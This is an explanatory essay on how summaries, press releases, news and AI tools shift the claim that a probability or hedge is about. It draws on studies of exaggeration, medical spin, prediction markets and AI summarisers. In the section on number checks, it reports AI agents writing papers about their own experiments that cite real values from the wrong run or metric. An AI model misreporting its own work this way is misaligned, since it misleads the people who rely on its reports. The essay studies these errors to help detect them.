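# How AI Summaries Change What a Probability or Hedge Is About

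## What a probability claim says, and how a summary can change it

A probability claim states how likely something is, either with a number ("a 30% chance of rain") or with a word ("rain is likely"). In both cases the probability belongs to a proposition, which is what a sentence says is the case, such as that rain will fall in Berlin tomorrow. Mathematicians often speak instead of the probability of an event or an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that the formal theory is the same whichever term is used.

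People and large language models (LLMs) can both keep a text's number and topic in a summary but change the proposition that the number applies to. LLMs are the programs behind AI chatbots, and people increasingly use them to shorten and reword documents. The reader of such a summary sees a real figure attached to a claim that was not assessed in the source. *Proposition drift* is a change, between source and summary, in the proposition that a probability or hedge applies to. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot exclude".

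### The parts of a claim

Consider an invented sentence from a panel of hydrologists:

> We judge it likely that, if emissions stay high, the river will flood the lower town at least once by 2050, with floods coming twice as often as they did last century.

It has seven parts: an event, a condition, a group, a time window, a comparison, a source and a strength.

The event is a flood, and readers need to know how much water counts as one. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that even "tiger" needs an unambiguous definition before anyone can estimate the number of tigers in India. Weather forecasters deal with the same problem by counting rain only if it reaches a minimum, such as 0.2 mm.

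The condition is that emissions stay high. A *conditional probability* is the probability of A assuming that B is true, written P(A|B). A fair die has a one in six chance of landing on 1, but a one in three chance given that it lands on an odd number. The panel's "likely" assumes that emissions stay high, and readers can't tell from the sentence how probable that is.

The group is the lower town. In a medical claim it would be a set of patients. The general term is *reference class*, which means the set of people, cases or occasions over which someone calculates a percentage. The reference class of a single forecast can be hard to identify. If the panel had simulated a thousand high-emissions futures and counted the ones with a flood, all thousand would be the forecast's reference class.

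The time window runs to 2050. It matters because almost any flood becomes likely if the window is long enough.

The comparison is with last century, and strictly speaking it is a second claim riding on the first. Comparisons of this kind usually come as a *relative risk*, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. An *absolute risk* is the share of a stated group to whom the event happens in a stated time. "Twice as often" could mean two floods a century where there was one, or twenty where there were ten, and the panel's sentence does not settle which. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, advise communicators to give relative figures together with baselines or absolute changes for this reason. (In medicine the *baseline risk* is the risk in the group without the exposure or treatment. Here it is last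 century's flooding.)

The source is the panel. van der Bles and colleagues call the people who assess an uncertainty its "owners" and distinguish them from the people who communicate it, such as journalists or press officers. Naming the owner affects what a claim means, as well as who gets credit for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main concepts of probability: the support that evidence gives to a claim, a person's confidence in it, and a physical tendency in the world, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. "We judge it likely" expresses the panel's confidence. If a summary leaves out the panel, readers can mistake "likely" for a physical fact about the river.

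Last comes the strength, here the word "likely". A number could do the same job.

Now suppose that someone summarises the sentence as "The town will flood; the risk has doubled."

| Part | Panel's sentence | Summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | at least one flood | a flood | roughly kept |
| Condition | if emissions stay high | none | dropped |
| Group | the lower town | the town | widened |
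| Time window | by 2050 | none | dropped |
| Comparison | floods twice as often as last century | "the risk has doubled" | baseline dropped, and a projection turned into a past event |
| Source | the panel's judgement | none | dropped |
| Strength | likely | will | raised to certainty |

The summary keeps only the event more or less intact. The comparison also changes in a less obvious way, because the summariser replaced a rate with a risk. Doubling the frequency of floods does not double the chance of at least one flood by 2050, because some of the extra floods fall in periods that would have had a flood anyway.

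Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests testing changes like these by looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. The panel's sentence permits a future in which emissions fall and the river never leaves its banks, but "The town will flood" rules that future out. The test doesn't require knowing what the river will do, and it works even on small edits. If "roughly 1.5 percent water" becomes "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent fits the source but makes the rewrite false.

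The test misses edits that only weaken a claim. If an editor cuts just the words "by 2050" from the panel's forecast, a flood in 2090 would also satisfy it, but the edit rules out nothing that the panel allowed. An editor will catch this by also running the test in reverse, looking for situations that the rewrite permits and the source rules out or makes unlikely.

### Changes of strength and changes of proposition

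A change of strength alters how certain a claim is but keeps the same proposition. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text reporting evidence to suggest that X may cause Y, which is rewritten to conclude that X causes Y. When the rewrite is more certain than the original, this is *certainty inflation*. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) splits each uncertain statement in doctors' notes into a cue and a target. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia", so a summariser who writes only "pneumonia" has dropped the cue.

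Human editors do this too, sometimes with large consequences. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as part of its case for war. According to van der Bles and colleagues, an independent investigation, the Butler Review, reported in 2004 that there had been no deliberate distortion. But it found that the dossier left out, or did not make clear enough, expressions of uncertainty in the non-public intelligence assessments.

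In a change of proposition, the summary keeps the number or hedge but applies it to a different claim. Suppose the hydrologists had written "a 70% chance" instead of "likely". The summary "there is a 70% chance that the town will flood" repeats their figure exactly but omits the condition that emissions are high. The hydrologists never gave an overall probability of a flood by 2050, and theirs could be well below 70% if they think high emissions are improbable and floods are much rarer without them.

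Researchers who study science news already score certainty and generalisation separately, and a news sentence can get either one right while getting the other wrong. The annotation guide in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) has a scale for certainty, running from "Sunscreen might prevent skin cancer" to "Sunscreen prevents skin cancer". It has a separate question about generalisation, which covers cases such as a finding about diabetes in one demographic group being reported as a finding about diabetes in general.

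The line between changing a claim's certainty and changing its proposition is not perfectly sharp. Replacing "often" with "always" changes the proposition, because frequency is part of what is being claimed, though it can feel like an increase in certainty. Kaliutau planted 80 edits in short passages to test whether models would catch them. Only 40 altered a modal word such as "may", while 29 altered a frequency or quantity ("some streams" to "all streams") and 11 altered precision.

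The familiar forecast "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" has undergone both kinds of change. The US National Weather Service defines the probability of precipitation as the likelihood of a measurable amount falling, during a specified period, at any given point in the forecast area. In practice, the forecast means that at least a little rain falls on three out of ten days following conditions like today's. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens to choose among three readings: rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, or rain in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the days reading. In each of the four European cities, respondents most often chose the time reading and most often called the days reading the least appropriate.

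These respondents got the number right but misunderstood what it was the probability of. Their misreading also added certainty, because on the time and region readings it will definitely rain tomorrow, and only where or for how long is uncertain. Italian journalists made the other error. A meteorologist told the researchers that when forecasters supplied percentages, journalists turned them into "it will rain or it will not rain".

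The harm a changed proposition does depends on the decision. Survey respondents also gave the probability of rain at which they would carry an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answers were close, at 55.9% for those who chose the days reading, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region.

### Why a changed proposition is harder to notice

The same confusion can do more harm when the probability is a medical risk. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients starting Prozac, an antidepressant, that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, and a good number were anxious about it. The psychiatrist discovered the misunderstanding only after switching to "out of every 10 people", seeing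 that patients seemed more at ease, and realising that nobody had ever checked what the percentage meant to them. When a statement doesn't specify the reference class, listeners fill one in from their own point of view, and the researchers say the resulting misunderstanding is "likely to go unnoticed".

Someone checking a summary for lost hedges can look for particular words. Du and colleagues listed 91 cue words and phrases that a program can find in a clinical note by matching patterns. A similar list for propositions is hard to imagine, because a condition, a date or a group can be worded in almost any way. When a summary drops one of these, the sentence can still read as complete and natural, as in "There is a 70% chance that the town will flood."

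A number gives false reassurance, because the obvious check is whether it appears in the source, and a misused number can pass that check. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured how badly the check can fail by hand-labelling 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. Among the claims without proper support, about four in five used a real value from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that looked only for the value somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. The rates may not apply to summaries of another author's document, but the check fails on a drifted summary for the same reason, because the number is in the source. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports a similar error, which an investment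 practitioner found when reading AI-written memos against their sources. Some figures came from the right document but the wrong place in it, such as the neighbouring row of a table.

Machines, at least, also have trouble catching changes of strength. Kaliutau showed the 80 planted edits to four LLM judges (language models that grade other text). The judges saw each edit in the otherwise unchanged passage and also in a version that Gemma 4 31B, one of the four judges, had reworded around it. Rewording raised the rate of wrongful approval by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. One judge approved a reworded passage even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The edits include changes of both strength and proposition, so the headline figures do not show which kind the judges miss more often. The argument that a changed proposition is harder to notice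 rests mainly on how people and programs check text.

### Hallucination and calibration

Proposition drift can be confused with two better-known problems with AI text. One is *hallucination*, in which a model produces content without support. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) repeats a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify. Proposition drift can happen without any invented material. Every noun in "the town will flood; the risk has doubled" has a basis in the panel's sentence, but the summary dropped the words around them that mattered.

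In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) study conclusions in AI-written research reports that are stronger or broader than the cited evidence warrants. They call this smoothing and class it as a special case of hallucination. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions, with a model scoring each claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading, which includes pure hallucination). In every combination of system and question set, at least 22% of claims scored 3 or more, but no more than 7.4%, and usually less than 2%, scored 5. These results give a reason to distinguish smoothing from plain invention, because an editor who checked only for made-up content would miss most of the claims that scored 3 or more.

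*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% probability, for example, happen about 30% of the time. Belem and colleagues treat the certainty a text expresses as separate from both calibration and whether the claim is true. The proposition that a probability is about is also separate from both. So whether a summariser reports a panel's forecasts accurately doesn't depend on how well calibrated the panel is.

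The two do interact, because scoring a forecast requires knowing exactly what it predicted. A meteorologist whose 30% forecasts are followed by rain on three days in ten is well calibrated. If someone scored the same forecasts as though "30%" meant rain for 30% of the day, they would look wrong on every dry day. The flood summary is worse because it gives no date, so no number of years without a flood could count against it.

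## How press releases and news reports already change scientific claims

Scientific findings usually reach the public after several people have reworded them, and the claims change along the way. Researchers condense their paper into an abstract, a press officer writes a press release, and journalists draw on the release. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a paper that linked higher magnesium intake to lower risks of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. In a Reuters story, this became a suggestion that magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits", and in a tweet it became "#Magnesium saves lives". The tweet is too strong. The news story sounds careful, but it replaced four named outcomes with health benefits in general, and a correlation with a possible effect.

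### Press releases and the news that follows

Much of the evidence comes from researchers at Cardiff University. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for exaggeration in causal claims, in advice, and in what animal studies imply for people.

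The analysis of causal claims included only studies that observed a correlation without running an experiment. Coders placed each text's main claim on a seven-step scale: "no statement", "no relationship", "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". In releases and news stories, they looked for the main claim in the headline and first two sentences. They rated advice on a four-step scale, from none to explicit advice to the public. For studies of animals, cells or simulations, they recorded whether a text presented the result as a finding about people, for instance by referring to "a pregnant woman's stress". A release or story counted as exaggerated if it scored higher than anything in the paper.

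This coding captures changes in how strongly a claim is stated, such as "might increase" becoming "increases". It also captures changes in what is claimed, such as "associated with" becoming "increases" or an animal result being restated as a human one.

The Cardiff researchers later repeated the study twice. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues coded 534 releases from journals such as the *Lancet* and *Nature*. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), Bratton, Adams and colleagues coded 348 newer university releases. The table shows how often releases exaggerated the paper's claims, and how often news stories did so when the release was exaggerated and when it was not.

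| Claim | Press releases | Releases exaggerated | News exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal | journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Causal | universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal to human | universities, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animal to human | universities, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
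| Advice | universities, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | journals, 2011 | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Advice | universities, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

The results for causal claims hardly vary between samples. The results for advice vary more, and the newest sample shows no link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news reports. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the cause. If a study links chocolate to less disease and a press officer adds a warning not to overindulge, they count the warning as exaggeration unless it is also in the paper.

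Applying the 2011 percentages to the number of stories in each group gives a rough estimate of how often exaggerated causal claims in the news followed a press release that had already exaggerated. The share was about seven in ten for university releases and a little over half for journal releases. So journalists add some exaggeration, but more of it comes from the releases.

Journalists copy a great deal. *When Medical News Comes from Press Releases* (Taylor, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined 312 news reports of a single analysis that linked processed meat to pancreatic cancer. Three texts appeared to account for the content of over 85% of the stories: the journal's press release, a BBC story and an article on NHS Choices, a British health service website. The press release met only 5 of 11 quality criteria, while the NHS Choices article met 10. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole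 link between overstatement in press releases and in the news, because some studies invite overstatement from press officers and journalists independently.

Older work on genetics news is less clear about where distortion begins. Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009), in *Lost in Translation?*, compared 23 press releases about genes and cancer-related outcomes with 71 news stories that followed. They found no clear trend toward stories making genes sound more decisive than the releases had. The releases already left out qualifications and used oversimplified phrases such as "fat gene". However, the University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News* (2010) described an analysis in which the same three researchers found that the main problem arose between the release and the final story. Both results can be right, because a news story can misrepresent a study without making its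 claim stronger.

### Whether careful press releases lose coverage

The Cardiff studies found little evidence that exaggeration attracts journalists, though press officers might exaggerate because they expect it to. Among the 2011 university releases on correlational studies, 57% of those with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the rest, a gap that chance could easily produce. When Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal releases, 63% of those with a caveat about causation got coverage, compared with 47% of those without. Such caveats appeared in 46% of stories based on a release that had one, and in 10% of other stories.

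Bratton and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Schat and colleagues, who studied 129 Dutch university press releases from 2015 and found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get news coverage. None of these comparisons can separate the effect of a release's wording from the effect of how interesting the research was.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial on 312 press releases, which nine press offices sent in shortly before issuing them. For one group of releases, the researchers suggested causal wording that matched the evidence, with "may" or "is associated with" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments. For a second group, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant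 synonym change. The press offices could refuse any of the suggestions.

Releases assigned to the matched wording got coverage 55% of the time, the same rate as the others. Those assigned to the added sentence got coverage 53% of the time, against 56% for the others. But the trial was a weak test of whether caution reduces coverage, because it changed so few releases. Of the 144 assigned to matched wording, 55 already had it, 30 made no causal claim, and press offices accepted the suggested change in only 35. Many control releases were also already well worded. Press officers may have been improving anyway. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a decline in overstated releases after researchers drew attention to the problem. Unsurprisingly, the trial's effect on the news was small, with 56% of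 headlines matching the evidence in the groups with suggested wording and 52% in the others.

Adams and colleagues also grouped the releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did, and 32% when it did not. Both groups received almost the same coverage. This comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, because press offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways. A press officer can reasonably conclude that cautious wording is unlikely to reduce coverage much, though a modest reduction remains possible.

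### Distortions measured sentence by sentence

The Cardiff researchers took three to four hours to code one paper with its press release and news stories. To study many more texts, researchers need a program that first matches sentences in news stories to the corresponding sentences in papers. Wright and colleagues built a dataset called SPICED to train programs for this step. Each of its 6,000 pairs contains a finding from a paper and a sentence from a news story or a tweet. People with a relevant degree scored 3,600 of the pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). The rest were easy cases, which the researchers scored automatically.

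The score's main use is to supply matched pairs for closer study, including Belem and colleagues' tests of language models. Wright and colleagues also used a model trained on the scores to compare outlets broadly, and found that press releases and science and technology sites changed findings less than general news outlets did. The score does not measure accuracy because, as Wright and colleagues point out, two sentences can describe the same finding equally badly. It also does not show whether a claim became stronger or weaker.

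*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* builds on SPICED, using 800 pairs that matched closely but were not nearly identical. Annotators labelled each sentence's causal claim and rated its certainty on a four-point scale, without comparing it with the other version. For generality, they compared the two sentences in each pair and decided which was more general. For sensationalism, they picked the most and least sensational sentences in each set of four.

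In news stories, 42.5% of findings became more general, 33% became more certain and 14% gained a stronger causal claim. In tweets, 67% became more general, while the other two figures were about the same. Certainty changed in 60% of all pairs and rose in about 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%. On balance, people therefore add much less certainty than the 33% figure alone suggests.

A report can express less certainty than the paper it covers and still misrepresent the finding. One paper confidently reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The report on it speculated that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. A certainty score counts this as a weaker claim, even though the report widened the group from fathers to parents and turned a correlation into a cause.

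These percentages are not very reliable because the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement averaged about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they rated the two sentences in each pair separately, some apparent changes will be noise from this disagreement, even after the statistical weighting that the researchers used to combine the labels. The causal results also depend heavily on the method. Annotators found the same causal relation in only 45.5% of pairs, but a trained classifier with fewer categories, run on 35,150 pairs from papers and news, labeled the relation as unchanged in the vast majority of news findings.

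### What the figure of 30% counts

Belem and colleagues write that around 30% of human-written scientific findings are inflated when they pass through the media. They cite three of the studies above, but those studies counted different things.

- Brechman and colleagues found no clear trend towards stronger claims in the news, so their study gives little support to any figure for inflation there.
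- Sumner and colleagues, in their 2016 study of journal releases, found stronger causal claims in 21% of releases and 38% of news stories, counting only correlational research. For advice the figures were 23% and 27%, counting only cases where the paper, the release or the news gave some.
- *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions* comes closest to 30%, with certainty rising in 33% of matched pairs. The same pairs would give 14% for causal claims in the news, or 42.5% for generality.

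30% is a reasonable middle value for a mixed group of measurements, but it is not the share of scientific findings that the media inflate. The figure no longer specifies the event, the reference class or the comparison. A clumsier but more exact statement, which specifies all three, would be that 38% of British national news stories following journal press releases on correlational health research in 2011 made a stronger causal claim than the paper.

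### Spin in medical abstracts

The Cardiff researchers used each paper's own wording as their standard, so they could not count exaggeration that began in the paper. Medical researchers call one form of this *spin*, meaning reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results support. Spin is easiest to recognise when a trial's primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment, shows no statistically significant difference between the groups, meaning that chance could plausibly explain any difference seen. The trial's authors may then play down this result and emphasise a more favourable secondary outcome, or present the lack of a clear difference as proof that two treatments work equally well.

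In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) tracked spin from trial abstracts to news stories. Of 41 trials with both a press release and news coverage, 17 had spin in the abstract's conclusions. In 16 of those, the same spin appeared in the release and the news. Of the 24 trials without spin in the abstract's conclusions, three had spin in the release. This suggests that, for treatment trials, most of the distortion begins in the abstract. However, the sample is small, and judging spin takes some interpretation.

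Spin can sway specialists as well. In a 2014 experiment, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues took abstracts from 30 cancer trials with no significant difference on any primary outcome, and wrote a version of each without the spin. They hid the drug names and kept the lengths similar. Clinicians and cancer researchers rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Caught in the Web of Words* that the abstracts with spin scored 0.71 points higher on average, even though the experts rated those studies as less rigorous.

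One abstract in the set concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as" treatment B for advanced breast cancer. The disease had progressed under A at 0.92 times the rate under B, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. That interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, includes both a useful benefit from A and a modest disadvantage. The abstract therefore presented an inconclusive result as a finding that A was no worse. The rewritten conclusion, that A "was not more effective", also goes too far, strictly speaking, because failing to show a difference does not show that there is none.

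### Language models and spin

Yun and colleagues gave the same pairs of abstracts to 22 language models and asked them the same questions. When the abstract contained spin, all 22 raised their rating of the treatment's benefit more than the experts had. The researchers also asked the models whether an abstract contained spin. The models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that scored above 80% on this task were more easily swayed by spin than the experts.

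The models then summarized each abstract in plain language for a reader at about the level of a ten-year-old. Three of the models that were good at detecting spin rated the treatment from these summaries alone. They rated it 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the original abstract had spin. Which model had written the summary made much less difference.

The favourable slant clearly survived the simplification. The size of the effect on human readers is unknown, because no patients read the summaries and the raters were models that overreact to spin. The two versions of an abstract could differ in content as well as tone. In the breast cancer example, the version without spin included death rates that the original left out, so a reader had some grounds for rating the treatment differently. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

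A summary is *faithful* if its source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is right. A faithful summary can therefore pass on a changed claim. If a model reports that treatment A is at least as effective as B, an editor may find the same claim in the abstract's conclusion. To catch the problem, the editor has to compare that conclusion with the trial's results. If the source is a press release, the editor has to check it against the paper. For a third of the 2011 university releases on correlational research, a flawless summary of the release's main claim would have overstated the paper's causal claim.

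## When "will be confirmed" becomes "is true"

Some forecasts are about whether anyone will report, detect or announce something, rather than about the thing itself. "There is a 14% chance that the government will confirm X this year" is a forecast about what the government will do. A summary that shortens it to "there is a 14% chance of X" keeps the number and the topic but changes the event being forecast. The two probabilities can be very different, because governments don't confirm everything that is true and sometimes confirm things that are false.

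### A market on what officials will state

Prediction markets, such as the large exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi, are an example. Traders bet on future events by buying shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share costs 14 cents, traders as a group give the event roughly a 14% chance.

Polymarket and Kalshi both run markets on whether the US will confirm that aliens exist. Under the rules of Polymarket's *US Confirms That Aliens Exist?*, "Yes" wins if the president, a cabinet member, a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or any federal agency "definitively states that extraterrestrial life or technology exists" by a deadline. The terms of Kalshi's *ALIENS* are nearly the same, and they exclude statements officials make in a private capacity. Neither set of rules requires the statement to be true. If an agency found alien microbes but kept them secret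 until after the deadline, "Yes" would lose.

In mid-March, Polyguana's *Will the US confirm that aliens exist before 2027?*, a page that tracks Polymarket, showed a price of 14% for the contract with a deadline at the end of 2026. After Polymarket settled an earlier contract, with a deadline of 30 June, as "No", its page showed the end-of-year contract at 7%.

A Kalshi article on the market says that traders are "trying to predict government behavior", not whether life exists somewhere in the universe. The price moves in February 2026 fit that description. On 14 February, former president Barack Obama said of aliens, "They're real, but I haven't seen them", and the price briefly rose. Obama then explained that life elsewhere was statistically likely and that he had seen no evidence of contact. Five days later, President Trump announced that agencies would release their files on UFOs. According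 to the website AlienWP, Kalshi's price jumped from 17.3% to 28.4%. Briceño (2026) reports in *In Context* that when Trump was asked that day whether aliens were real, he replied, "I don't know if they're real or not". A promise to open the files makes an announcement more likely, but it is weak evidence that aliens exist.

### What a price of 14% implies about existence

Let C be the event that an official confirms extraterrestrial life by the deadline, and E the proposition that it exists. Confirmation can come about in two ways, correctly or mistakenly, so its probability is the sum of two parts:

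P(C) = P(C|E) × P(E) + P(C|not E) × P(not E)

The market price estimates only P(C). Two traders can agree on it while disagreeing almost completely about whether aliens exist. In this invented example, Ana thinks life is common in the universe but that officials are unlikely to find or announce it this year. Ben doubts alien life exists, but thinks the government would probably know and say so if it did.

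| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life exists | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of confirmation if it exists | 15% | 50% |
| Chance of confirmation if it doesn't | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of confirmation overall | 13.5% + 0.5% = 14% | 5% + 9% = 14% |
| Chance that life exists, after a confirmation | 96% | 36% |
| Chance that life exists, if the deadline passes without one | 89% | 6% |

Neither trader would see a reason to buy or sell at 14 cents. The last two rows show how much each would learn from the outcome. If officials say nothing by the deadline, Ana's 90% falls by only one point. Ben's 10% falls to 6%, because Ben expected them to speak up if they had anything to report.

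Rearranging the equation gives P(E) = (P(C) − P(C|not E)) / (P(C|E) − P(C|not E)). A reader needs both conditional probabilities to get from the price to the chance that life exists, and the exchange publishes neither. If officials never confirmed anything false, the formula would reduce to 0.14 / P(C|E), so the 14% price would be the minimum chance that life exists, and the true chance could be as high as 100%.

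Kalshi's article compares the aliens market with one, then priced at 49%, on whether astronomers will confirm a new interstellar object in 2026. Astronomers have already found several of these objects, which come from outside the solar system, so nobody would read 49% as the chance that they exist. The same misreading is easier to make with aliens because their existence is in doubt.

### Moving the deadline

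Readers can check whether a price could be a probability of existence by comparing prices for different deadlines. *Will the U.S. confirm that aliens exist?*, a page from the wallet app Solflare, listed five deadlines in May 2026, and Robinhood's *Will the U.S. confirm that aliens exist* listed the same five later.

| Confirmation before | Solflare, May 2026 | Robinhood, later |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 5% | 1% |
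| September 2026 | 9% | 4% |
| 2027 | 18% | 10.1% |
| 2028 | 29% | 22% |
| 20 January 2029 | 36% | 30% |

A longer deadline gives officials more time to make a statement, so the price rises, but it doesn't change whether extraterrestrial life exists. Anyone who read the May prices as the probability of existence would have to believe on the same day that it was both 5% and 36%. In the equation, P(E) stays fixed down each column while the two conditional probabilities grow.

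The check works for any forecast with several dates. If a company's engineers give a 10% chance of finding a fault by June and a 40% chance of finding it by December, neither figure can be the chance that the fault is there now.

### When the report and the fact come apart

*Resolution criteria* are the rules that settle what counts as the event in a prediction market. They usually point to some kind of report, because an exchange needs something it can look up. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, describes a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The criteria relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the market closed, the institute's map falsely showed the town in Russian hands, a real case of C without E. Polymarket paid out on "Yes", and the advance then vanished from the map.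 The institute called the edit that added it "unapproved" and fired a member of staff.

A market's criteria can also be narrower than the ordinary meaning of its title. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. Polymarket had a market on a US invasion, but its rules defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory, so it settled on "No". Viewers who see only a title and a price can't anticipate this. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes a CNN ticker that gave a 36% chance of the US taking control of any part of Greenland before 21 January 2029. The ticker kept the deadline, but one line has no room to define "control".

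Commentators sometimes replace the criteria with different ones. *Will the U.S. confirm that aliens exist before 2027?*, a trading-tips page credited to Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), argued that 18% was too high because "Yes" required a "5-sigma scientific threshold", a very strict standard of statistical significance. Kalshi's terms contain no such threshold, so the page's 5% estimate was for an event much harder to bring about than the one traders were betting on.

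The swap could affect plans for a disease outbreak. After hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%, and later at 5%. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) made clear that the odds were for a declaration. A hospital manager who heard only "a 19% chance of a pandemic" would miss that the organisation could declare one late, or not at all.

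### Beliefs, reports, searches and tests

A summary can turn a belief into a fact in the same way. "Officials believe that the dam is safe" is a claim about what officials believe, but a summary that shortens it to "The dam is safe" makes a claim about the dam. If 70% of engineers in a survey think that the dam is safe, the chance that it is safe is not necessarily 70%, because those engineers may all be relying on the same faulty inspection.

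Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, call the loss of a source *attribution drift*. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the US, and asked questions that a reporter might ask. A senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Even when the tools hedged with "is seen as", they left out who saw it that way. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement, but that count includes other types of error, and only one researcher coded the answers. The study shows that attribution drift happens, but it doesn't measure how often.

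More direct evidence comes from AI assistants that save short notes about earlier conversations. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 compress eight notes into 25 words in total. One note contained a claim with a comment in brackets on its source or certainty. The model dropped the claim 52% of the time, kept it with its qualification 21% of the time, and stored it as plain fact 28% of the time. When it kept the claim, then, it more often than not stored it as fact. The word limit was extreme, and Kwon found much less loss when the model had more room.

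An earlier paper of Kwon's, *FACTWASH* (2026), examined faulty notes of this kind. Of 20 faulty notes based on conversations that contained hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on scope. Of 29 faulty notes based on business emails, only two had, and the rest were simply wrong. *Explicit, Not Longer* mistakenly cites the 55% as a share of all notes drawn from hearsay, instead of a share of the faulty ones.

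Language models also mix up belief and truth when they answer questions. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. The models' accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false, apparently because they checked whether X was true instead of what the user had said. Telling them not to fact-check raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe" and three similar phrases, so the models could usually keep the two questions apart when told which to answer. The study tested only models that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

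A report that X happened is evidence for X only to the extent that such reports appear more often when X is true. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), three models acting as judges accepted 6–7% of false claims about familiar facts when they saw the claims alone. After seeing three differently worded reports, they accepted 25–51%. They accepted genuine updates to familiar facts only slightly more often (28–53%). The reports made the judges more willing to believe a claim without making them much better at telling true claims from false ones.

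Summaries of searches need similar care. In 2024 the Pentagon's UFO office said it had found "no evidence of extraterrestrial beings, activity, or technologies", according to PolitiFact. That statement describes the result of a search, and how much it counts against aliens depends on how likely the search was to find them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that X exists, and a search that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to 44% if the search would detect an existing X 20% of the time, and to 5% if it would do so 95% of the time. Either result could be reported as "no evidence of X", but a summary that changes this to "there is no X" is roughly justified only in the second case.

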